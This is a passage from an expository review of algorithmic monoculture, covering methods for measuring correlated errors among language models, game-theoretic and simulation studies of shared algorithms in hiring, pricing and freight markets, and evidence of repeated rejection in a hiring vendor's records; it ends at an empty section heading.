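In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) studied predictions about people, such as someone's income level. They contrasted monoculture with model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently. Two models that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions can disagree on up to 40% of cases, which happens when they never err on the same case.

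They tested 50 language models on six tasks with four versions of the prompt. To compare models of similar accuracy, their published code selects those within five percentage points of the best. The results fell between the two extremes. Models were measurably similar, but they rarely all failed the same person, and rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. These results are less alarming than those from the leaderboards, though the tasks were also different.

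### Allowing for difficult questions

Jo and colleagues tested directly whether difficulty could account for the earlier findings. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

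Φ(aθ + b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, converts any number into a probability, giving 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1. If a is 1, a model with ability 1 has an 84% chance on a question with b = 0, but only 50% on a harder question with b = −1.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a simpler version, the Rasch model, which leaves out *a*, and a more flexible version in which particular language models can do unexpectedly well on particular questions.

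After fitting the formula, Jo and colleagues calculated a residual for each answer by subtracting the predicted probability of a right answer from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with an 84% chance of being right has a residual of 0.16 if it is right and −0.84 if it is wrong. If two models are independent apart from ability and difficulty, their residuals should be uncorrelated. A positive correlation means that they are right and wrong together more often than the null model predicts.

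They applied this to 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face, and compared four null models. Three did not account for differences in difficulty: the baselines from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues, and a version of item response theory that included only ability. The fourth included difficulty. In the main analysis, each "item" was a question paired with one answer option, so this null model could also account for tempting wrong options. Treating each whole question as one item gave similar results.

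Adding difficulty shrank the excess correlations, and some became negative. On HELM, the apparent monoculture virtually disappeared. On Hugging Face, some of it remained.

Part of the fall is built into the method. The analyst estimates each question's difficulty from the same models whose agreement is being tested, so the models' residuals on that question sum to roughly zero. With m models, this pushes the average correlation between pairs to about −1/(m − 1), or −0.014 for 72 models. An average near zero is therefore almost guaranteed and cannot show that the models are independent. The method can still detect that some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

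### Null models that explain everything

Difficulty is only one of many things an analyst could add. A second dimension of ability might separate mathematics from reading, and a third law from medicine. Jo and colleagues call a sequence of such additions a null ladder. Each step can reproduce everything the previous one could, so the best fit never gets worse. They fitted up to 64 dimensions to both datasets, and the leftover correlations fell towards zero.

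They also proved that a sufficiently rich null model can reproduce any pattern of agreement. With three models, there are only eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. Suppose we give every question a hidden type that records its pattern, such as "right, right, wrong". Knowing the type fixes each model's result and leaves no correlation to explain, so the models count as independent given the type, even if they are exact copies.

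This null model is useless because it only relabels the data. A plausible null model can do the same thing less obviously. If a second dimension represents mathematical skill, most people would accept that agreement between two good mathematicians isn't a sign of monoculture. But if it represents descent from the same base model, the analyst has built monoculture into the definition of independence, so the agreement it causes is counted as independent. The null model can fit the data equally well in both cases.

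Jo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing null models from theory, by deciding in advance which sources of agreement are expected and which are the object of study. An analyst should then try several reasonable null models. A result that holds across all of them is fairly secure, but if the results differ, the analyst has to find out why.

The right choice also depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine models that classified pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when the study's independence baseline predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and by a standard formula this made the panel worth about as much as 2.2 independent judges:

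9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Some of these joint failures may happen because the items are hard, which would weaken the claim that the judges share a hidden bias. The reason matters much less to someone deciding whether to pay for nine votes, because extra votes add little when all the judges fail on the same items.

### How uniform models hide their uniformity

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues changed the set of models instead of the null model. They found that the method is least reliable when the models really are alike.

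For example, suppose models A1 and A2 answer every odd-numbered question correctly and every even-numbered one wrongly, while B1 and B2 do the opposite. Two of the four models succeed on each question, so all the questions look equally hard, and all the models look equally able. The null model therefore gives every model a 50% chance of success on every question and predicts that A1 and A2 will agree half the time. In fact they always agree, so the analyst correctly detects that they are alike.

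Without B1 and B2, both remaining models succeed on every odd-numbered question and fail on every even-numbered one. The best-fitting explanation is then that the odd-numbered questions are extremely easy and the even-numbered ones are nearly impossible. The residuals almost vanish, and so does the evidence of monoculture. A1 and A2 have not changed, but the analyst no longer has any model that succeeds on the even-numbered questions.

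The same thing happened in the experiment with real data. When the models were similar, the fitting procedure accounted for their agreement by rating questions as extremely hard or extremely easy. Jo and colleagues also proved a more general result using a diversity index, h, which is larger when the models and questions vary in more ways. Many different sets of abilities and difficulties may fit the data almost equally well, and the limit they derived on how far apart these sets can be is proportional to 1/√h, so quadrupling h halves the limit.

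So the HELM result does not show that HELM's models are independent. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two dimensions of ability, the 72 models still fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One dimension was enough to describe them, but that would also be true of a group of models trained in the same way. Testing for this possibility would require models from outside the group, such as more open-source ones.

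The Hugging Face models formed two distinct clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues compared accuracy on different types of question and found no support for the innocent explanation that the clusters had different specialities, such as mathematics and reading. The clusters more closely matched the models' origins, including who had contributed them and which model family they came from. A null model with a second dimension would have accounted for this pattern, but shared origin was part of what Jo and colleagues wanted to detect. They therefore kept the one-dimensional null model and concluded that the Hugging Face data contain some monoculture.

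This conclusion seems well supported, but it covers only groups of related models on a leaderboard where many people upload modified versions of the same few systems. It does not establish that all language models give similar answers.

Ali (2026) found something similar with a different method in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. He gave 24 fairly small models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than a single skill level per model would predict. The largest group depended on the letter of the correct answer, mostly because one model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time.

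Ali then asked each question four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time, and gave credit only when a model was right all four times. The remaining excess was barely significant, and it disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Counting near-duplicates as separate models can therefore create much of the apparent excess. But this test has the same limitation as Jo and colleagues' method, because a weakness common to all 24 models would make a question look hard.

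### Statistical and human baselines

Comparing models with a statistical baseline tests whether they agree more than expected given their abilities and the difficulty of the questions, which matters when looking for hidden connections between them. A human baseline is used to test whether decisions would become more alike if models replaced people. The coordination experiment used a human baseline and found that different models agreed more often than people did.

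Whether two models agree too much can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose two recruiters each independently approve a certain kind of applicant half the time, so they agree on 50% of these applicants. Two models each independently approve such applicants 90% of the time, so they agree on 82%. The models' agreement doesn't exceed the statistical baseline, but replacing the recruiters with them would still raise agreement by 32 percentage points.

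Models can also agree more than a statistical baseline but less than people do. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared several dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images. In both groups, results tended towards the extremes, with everyone right about a case or everyone wrong, but this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. On this measure, replacing the doctors with the models would have made outcomes less uniform overall. However, the models' results became more extreme for darker skin, and the doctors' did not. Comparing models with people only on average can therefore hide a problem for one group of patients.

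A human baseline has to measure how much people agree with each other. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how models and people from different cultures rate emotions. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. The models therefore agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, but they may not have been more uniform than people, who might also have agreed closely with each other.

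Another option is to compare people's work before and after they started using AI. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined code that programmers submitted to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, from 2019 to mid-2026. Programs often need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers increasingly used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch argues that AI made the wording of code more alike without necessarily making the underlying approaches more alike. This baseline measures the change people experienced, but other changes over the same years, such as in popular tutorials or shared code libraries, could also have contributed.

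Human answers might also help reveal uniformity that a purely statistical test misses. If all the models fail a question that most people find easy, a null model fitted only to the models' answers will rate the question as hard, so the shared failure will look expected. If the analyst estimates difficulty from people's answers instead, difficulty won't explain the failure. The estimate would need care, because different things are hard for models and for people. Language models receive text as tokens, for example, so they may all have trouble counting the letters in a word, even if different companies trained them on different data. That shared error would not suggest that the companies had copied each other, but a customer who switched models would still get the same mistake.

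## Does sharing an algorithm make collective results worse?

Sharing an algorithm can make collective results worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what its users relied on before. In models of hiring, the loss to employers is often small, and successful applicants may even benefit. In pricing, sellers can gain at their customers' expense. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations rather than real markets.

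### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can observe it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other evaluator's, or with an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

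They proved that if two conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever the other firm does. But both firms would do better if neither adopted this algorithm.

One condition is a "preference for the first position". It requires that when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different candidates at the top, each ranking's top candidate is better, on average, than its second. An independent ranking is then valuable to the firm that hires second, because the firm often gets that ranking's top choice, whereas a shared ranking always leaves it with the second choice.

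The other condition is a "preference for weaker competition", which means that the firm that hires second does better, on average, when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. A less accurate competitor is more likely to leave the best candidate available.

To see why the result follows, suppose a firm's competitor already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm prefers its own human evaluator, because a second opinion is valuable. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so two firms that share the algorithm each do only as well as a firm that uses a human against a competitor with the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its competitor used a human too, because it would face weaker competition. So both firms would be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm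 is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both still do worse than if they had both used humans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver has a reason to use it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking depends on how many pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With an accuracy of 2, each wrong pair halves the probability. A human evaluator with this accuracy produces the correct order, ABC, with probability 8/21 and the reverse order, CBA, with probability 1/21. The evaluator puts A first 57% of the time.

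Now suppose the algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2, so it puts A first 60% of the time. The average values of the people hired are:

| | First hire | Second hire | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use humans | 1.4286 | 1.0544 | 1.2415 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.4776 | 1.0000 | 1.2388 |

The algorithm improves the first hire by 0.049 but makes the second hire worse by 0.054. The second choice in a shared ranking is worth exactly 1 on average, because A and C are equally likely to rank second.

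If only one firm uses the algorithm, it averages 1.2815 and its competitor averages 1.2271. One firm's payoffs are therefore:

| | Competitor uses a human | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Use a human | 1.2415 | 1.2271 |
| Use the algorithm | 1.2815 | 1.2388 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.2388, less than the 1.2415 it would get if neither used it.

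The loss is about 0.2%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below this range, a firm whose competitor has adopted the algorithm does better to keep its human evaluator. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough for both firms to gain from sharing it. At an accuracy of 2.2, the two firms together do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator.

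### How large can the loss be?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms lose about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. Much worse cases are possible if some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce, because sharing can then turn a positive total into a negative one.

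The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, an evaluator fills each place in the ranking by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first candidate is gone, the next name on the shared ranking is just as good, on average, as the top remaining name on an independent one. Sharing an algorithm therefore affects results in this model only through the algorithm's accuracy.

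Sharing can even help. In a test with 15 candidates and errors drawn from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often than a normal distribution, the firm that hired second did better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, but it ignores how much the candidates differ in quality. Its evaluators are as likely to swap two neighbours in the true ranking when one is much better as when the two are almost equally good. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore advise some caution about the result.

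They left open how bad the loss could be in general. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, bounded this loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the earlier paper.) The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, a state in which no firm gains by switching alone. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2, so firms that choose for themselves get at least half of the best total in any equilibrium.

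The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, earlier firms may have already hired some of the people whom later firms would hire in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium reaches at least half of that total because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could obtain it, on average, by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

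Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". The worst case, losing half of the total value, would still be serious, but the price of anarchy is only about 1.01 in the example with accuracies of 2 and 2.2.

The bound assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the rankings are badly biased, the loss can be much larger. The bound also applies only when firms can choose their advice freely, so it doesn't limit the harm if one vendor's algorithm is the only practical option.

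### Larger job markets

An example from Ballestero and colleagues shows that independent information can improve hiring even when no source is more accurate than another. Half of all job seekers are highly productive, and two firms together have enough jobs for half of them. Each firm's AI agent can screen applicants by their CVs or by their letters of recommendation, which are equally informative. If the agents use different sources, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if they use the same source. The agents are therefore playing a coordinated divergence game.

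The difference comes from how strict each firm can be. When both agents use CVs, the firms want the same applicants, so they have to set a low cut-off to fill their jobs. A highly productive applicant passes it 69% of the time. With different sources, the firms can set a higher cut-off, because each applicant has two chances to pass. A highly productive applicant passes each firm's cut-off 48% of the time, but passes at least one 73% of the time.

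*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends this reasoning to markets with many firms. Each firm estimates an applicant's true value with random error. Under monoculture the error is the same at every firm, while under polyculture each firm's error is independent. Applicants have their own preferences among firms, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their current matches.

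Suppose applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half of the applicants. Under monoculture, an applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of a job, and one with a true value of 0.4 has a 40% chance. Under polyculture, with 25 firms that evaluate applicants independently, the chances are about 98% and zero. An applicant then gets a job if their highest score passes the cut-off. Almost everyone gets at least one score far above their true value, so who is hired depends mostly on true value.

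Peng and Garg proved that, as the number of firms grows, firms under polyculture hire almost exactly the best applicants, while hiring under monoculture does not improve. This effect is much larger than in the model with two firms, but it requires extreme errors to be rare. In later work, they showed that if large errors are common enough, firms under polyculture end up choosing applicants at random, because the highest scores then mostly reflect luck.

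Monoculture is better for applicants on average, in the sense that everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. An applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them and can choose. Under polyculture, an applicant may pass only at a less desirable firm. The number of jobs is the same in both cases, but under monoculture a strong applicant with one unlucky score can get no job.

Polyculture also rewards people who send more applications, since each one is another chance at a high score, whereas under monoculture an extra application gets the same score. This matters for fairness in college admissions, where Peng and Garg note that US students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

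They tested the predictions by simulating a job market with census data on real people in Texas. Five firms with 1,000 jobs each tried to hire people with high incomes, with models that each relied on only two facts about a person. In 47 of 50 sets of five models, hiring was more accurate when every firm used a different model than when they all shared one of the five, whichever one it was. With data from California, this happened in only 19 of the 50 sets, although using different models was still more accurate than the average result of sharing one in 44 of them.

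### When everyone interviews the same people

A stable matching assumes that firms can keep making offers until their jobs are filled. Real firms have limited time for interviews, and they may waste it on candidates who accept another job. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) examined a market where all firms see the same scores and simultaneously choose whom to interview. A candidate's score is the probability of passing an interview, and a candidate with several offers picks one at random.

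Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the best two candidates have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. If both firms interview the best candidate, and the interviews always have the same result, the firms make 0.9 hires in total on average, or 0.45 each. If one firm interviews the other candidate instead, it averages 0.6 hires, and the total rises to 1.5. A firm that expects competition for the best candidate should therefore interview a lower-ranked one, even though both firms agree on the ranking.

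Baek and colleagues compared firms that always interview the top scorers with firms that take competition into account. When each firm can interview only a small share of the applicants, taking competition into account multiplies hires by a factor that approaches the number of firms, so ten firms would make nearly ten times as many hires. This is also close to the best a central planner could achieve, because a large pool usually contains another candidate who is almost as good and less in demand. A firm's best strategy may be to interview candidates from the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second tenth to avoid competition.

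But firms need to know how many others are interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues found that, even in a simplified case with two groups of applicants, a firm might need hundreds of past results to learn which group was the better choice. They conclude that hiring platforms would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate.

In this model, firms that share an algorithm don't have to behave identically, since they can respond to the same scores in different ways. But monoculture can still reduce the total number of hires in the model if firms follow the ranking naively and searches fail.

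### Pooled information

Polyculture does well in these models mainly because independent evaluators collectively know more than any one of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept this argument but think it has limited force.

Polyculture loses much of its advantage when everyone makes the same mistakes, and real evaluators are not independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a foreign accent, and different algorithms often learn from similar data. Competition should also limit the harm from sharing an algorithm, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. If new information is valuable enough, some firms will stop relying only on the shared algorithm.

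Their most important reply is that one algorithm can use all the information in a polyculture. An ensemble combines several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. If 25 independent scores each have a typical error of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 0.1. In a polyculture, each firm bases its decision on just one of these scores.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates to compare the three systems. The ensemble hired the best people, closely followed by polyculture. An ordinary shared algorithm, only as accurate as each of the separate ones, did somewhat worse. So the advantage of polyculture in these simulations came from more information, not from firms making different decisions.

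In the simulations, the ensemble had all of this information at no cost. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building such an ensemble would be practical. One vendor might use a personality test and another an applicant's social media posts, and collecting both for every applicant may cost more than it is worth. To reproduce the judgements of hiring managers at many firms, someone would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

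An ensemble also gains much less if the errors are correlated. If the errors in the 25 scores had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average would have a typical error of about 0.36 instead of 0.1.

### Exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that people discover too little under it. Suppose two restaurants open in a town, and the better one happens to serve its first few customers badly. If everyone follows the same recommendation app, they may all go to the other restaurant, and nobody finds out that the app was wrong. If people rely on several apps that don't share data, some may keep visiting the better restaurant.

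Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown odds and sees only the result of each choice. A greedy player always picks the machine with the best results so far, so some bad luck may lead them to permanently abandon the machine with better odds.

Hedden and Raghavan compared a single group of greedy players, who share all their results, with several separate groups that don't share results with each other. They proved that, over a long enough period, the single group is more likely to fail to produce the evidence needed to identify the better machine. If three separate groups each had an independent 10% chance of abandoning that machine, all three would do so once in a thousand cases. In the model, the groups' chances are not fully independent because they all see the same few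 results at the start, but having more groups still helps.

This result measures what society could learn by combining everyone's results at the end. Members of a group that has settled on the worse machine do not benefit until someone tells them what the combined results show.

Exploration can also happen within a monoculture. Search engines and other large platforms show some less promising results to learn more about them. People who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations also produce new information.

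Hiring forces some exploration because two firms can't hire the same person. To test whether this is enough exploration, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Firms always hired the available candidate who looked best on their current information, and every firm could see how well each hire performed. Firms in a polyculture still made better hires overall than firms sharing an ordinary algorithm, and they misjudged fewer candidates at the end. Firms sharing an ensemble that started with all of the firms' information made better hires than either group, and misjudged about as few candidates as firms in the polyculture.

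### Pricing

In the cases so far, decision-makers have mostly shared an interest in accuracy. In pricing, sellers may benefit from making the same mistakes, at their customers' expense.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer is willing to pay full price, and offers a discount to those it predicts are not. Suppose both algorithms are right 80% of the time. A customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no acceptable offer if both firms wrongly withhold the discount. This happens 4% of the time if the algorithms' errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the firms use the same algorithm. A customer who would pay full price has a 36% chance of being offered at least one discount if the errors are independent,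 but only 20% if the algorithm is shared.

Jo and colleagues proved that more correlated errors between firms always make customers worse off, provided the firms keep following their algorithms' predictions. The effect on the firms is mixed, because each wants its competitor to charge full price. Matching prices therefore helps a firm that charges full price, since it isn't undercut, but hurts one that offers a discount. The more readily customers switch to a cheaper offer, the more the firms benefit from matching prices.

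Firms may even prefer a less accurate algorithm if it makes them agree. Suppose a sale brings a profit of 3 at full price and 1 with a discount, and three-quarters of customers are willing to pay full price. When only one of two firms offers these customers the discount, 10% of them still pay full price at the other. Each firm earns an average of 0.90 per customer when both use the same algorithm with 60% accuracy, but 0.89 when they use independent algorithms with 70% accuracy.

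Firms wouldn't necessarily end up with the worse algorithm, because if both already use the more accurate independent ones, a firm that switches alone loses money. But Jo and colleagues argue that a public switch to a less accurate algorithm could be an invitation to collude. US law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices but generally allows them to set similar prices without an agreement. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a firm's deliberate choice of a worse algorithm that matches a competitor's as evidence of collusion.

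They also ran a test with California census data, in which two simulated firms predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Each firm could choose a more accurate type of model or a simpler type whose errors were more alike between the firms, even though they trained on different people. With some combinations of prices and customer behaviour, both firms earned more by using the simpler type. This shows that the effect does not require a shared vendor or identical data, but the prices and purchases were simulated.

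### A market that responds

Most of these models cover a single round of decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* instead follows a simulated freight market for thirty days. Each day, fifty language model agents, representing companies with goods to send, each rank three of twenty carriers. An agent's load goes to the first carrier on its list with enough capacity left. If none of the three has room, the load is not sent and the company pays a penalty.

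On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier, though which one depended on the carriers available. In one version of the market, for example, they favoured a carrier with a low price and high reliability. Each agent's choice was reasonable on its own, but no carrier could serve all the agents.

Rising prices then led the agents to spread out. A carrier that received requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20% the next day, up to a limit. Agents responded by trying cheaper carriers, including new ones with no customer ratings. The new carriers' ratings came to reflect their true quality within the thirty days, so the early concentration did not shut them out.

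Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the companies' net benefit. This fits Baek and colleagues' finding that information about competition helps firms avoid crowding. Dividing the companies among models from different vendors had no clear effect, which makes sense if the models all prefer the same carrier. But the companies had no private information about the carriers, so the simulation doesn't test the benefit of independent judgement found in the hiring models.

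### Evidence from real markets

Financial regulators have worried for some time that shared AI models could make investors buy and sell together. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI could make markets more fragile by encouraging this herding. If many investors rely on the same imperfect signal, prices may also become less informative, because they reflect one source's errors instead of many people's separate knowledge.

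The effect of shared AI tools on trading is hard to measure directly because traders rarely reveal which tools they use. Researchers can instead study outages of a popular AI service. An outage is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some behaviour but not the rest of the market. If trading becomes more varied during an outage, the service was probably making traders act more alike.

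The most direct field evidence comes from the cryptocurrency market. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as evidence that access to generative AI has led to algorithmic monoculture there. Even if traders have become more alike, showing that the market works less well would require a separate measure, such as how accurate prices are or how sharply they fall under stress.

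*AIDA* (2026) examines how AI outages affect crypto trading programs that profit from the order of transactions on a blockchain. The number of active addresses that exploit price differences between exchanges quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. During AI outages, traders released less new code, but programs already running kept trading as usual. This suggests that traders depend on AI mainly to write their programs, not to make each trade, so an outage slows many developers at once. The study does not establish whether the programs they write trade alike.

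Researchers have also used outages to study ordinary shares. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, He (2026) notes growing evidence that generative AI helps small investors trade on better information, but that the possible harm from herding remains largely unexplored. Singapore Management University's summary of a study of ChatGPT outages and share trading points out that this method cannot show whether investors use ChatGPT to understand information or to get direct trading recommendations. The two uses could have very different effects on how similar their trades are.

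For now, the risk to the wider financial system may be limited because little of that system depends on these tools. A Bank of England committee concluded in April 2026 that finance had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026).

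## Are the same people rejected everywhere?

A job market can work well on average even if every employer rejects the same few applicants. An overall rejection rate does not show this, because it counts ten rejections for one person the same as one rejection each for ten people. Records from one large hiring vendor show that its algorithms rejected the same people repeatedly, and more often than independent decisions would have. These repeated rejections do not leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed.

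### The objection

Hedden and Raghavan recount the story of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Behm applied for one job after another without success. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and scored him lower for it.

Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman developed the objection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a serious wrong in itself, but becomes one when it closes off a whole range of opportunities. For example, suppose one shop's software rejects everyone whose surname begins with Q. An applicant named Quinn can still apply to the shop next door. If every shop uses the same software, she cannot get a job in any of them, even though the rule is no more arbitrary than before.

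They think this is wrong even if the people affected have nothing else in common. Their objection therefore differs from a complaint about discrimination, which concerns groups defined by traits such as race or sex.

Creel and Hellman call the problem systemic exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) relates it to outcome homogenization and to what the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa calls algorithmic blackballing. Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people receive the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, a person is rejected by every decision-maker they applied to.

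The objection assumes that separate decision-makers would make different mistakes. In the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel describes human mistakes as "typically heterogenous". Some evidence supports this. In a study of large US employers cited by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022, 21% of firms were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faced prejudice at one firm therefore had a better chance at many others. But human decisions can vary without being independent, since recruiters often look for the same things.

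### Measuring repeated rejection

In the same 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of outcome homogenization:

homogenization = (share of people whom every decision-maker rejects) / (product of the decision-makers' rejection rates)

The denominator is the share of applicants whom everyone would reject if the decisions were independent. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decided independently, all three would reject 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of applicants. If they always made the same decision, all three would reject 50%, and the ratio would be 50 / 12.5 = 4. A ratio of 1 means that systemic rejection is as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

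Dividing by the expected rate allows a fair comparison between strict and lenient employers, but it hides how many people are affected. If three employers make identical decisions and reject 10% of applicants, the ratio is 100. If they reject 90%, the ratio is only 1.23, although nine in ten applicants are rejected by all three. It is therefore best to report the share of applicants rejected everywhere as well as the ratio.

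A ratio above 1 does not prove that employers share an algorithm, either. Suppose half of the applicants are well qualified, and each employer independently rejects 20% of them and 80% of the rest. Each employer still rejects half of all applicants. But the share with three rejections is now:

0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%

The ratio is about 2.1 only because some applicants are stronger than others. Differences in question difficulty cause the same problem when researchers test whether language models agree too much.

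Bommasani and colleagues first applied the ratio to prediction errors in their experiments on shared components. The effect of shared training data was usually larger for individuals than for racial groups. With a shared foundation model, outcomes were more homogeneous when developers trained only a simple final layer than when they adjusted the whole model, perhaps because training only the final layer leaves more of the model in common.

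In 2023, Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, so failures shared by every system rarely became less common. Both studies counted classification errors, and neither followed real people through several applications.

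### Four million applications to one vendor

The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues followed real applicants, using records from the hiring vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large companies.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Employers were very likely to reject the others without further consideration.

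Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Some people would get no recommendation by chance, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied to each position. This keeps each position's rejection rate the same but removes any connection between one person's results at different positions. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline at every number of applications, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

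If every position independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. The researchers' baseline does not match these rough figures exactly because it also accounts for differences between positions.

The 4% figure comes from only 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 20 of whom received no recommendation. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 received no recommendation. Most applicants, 84%, applied to just one position, so the data cannot show whether they would have been rejected repeatedly.

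These figures also count positions, not employers. The average employer had about 11 positions, and pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so some people may have received several of their rejections from one employer, or even from one model.

The models that pymetrics used at more than one company explain little of the result. Although 142 pairs of employers shared a model, very few people applied to both employers in a pair. Most people who were rejected repeatedly were assessed by different models that pymetrics had built in the same way.

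These people also had the same input each time. All positions used the same 12 core games, and pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days. If someone played badly one day, those results could count in every application they made for almost eleven months. Some of the repeated rejection may come from these stored results rather than from similarities between the models. Separating the two causes would require a test in which some applicants replayed the games for each application.

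### Comparison with other employers

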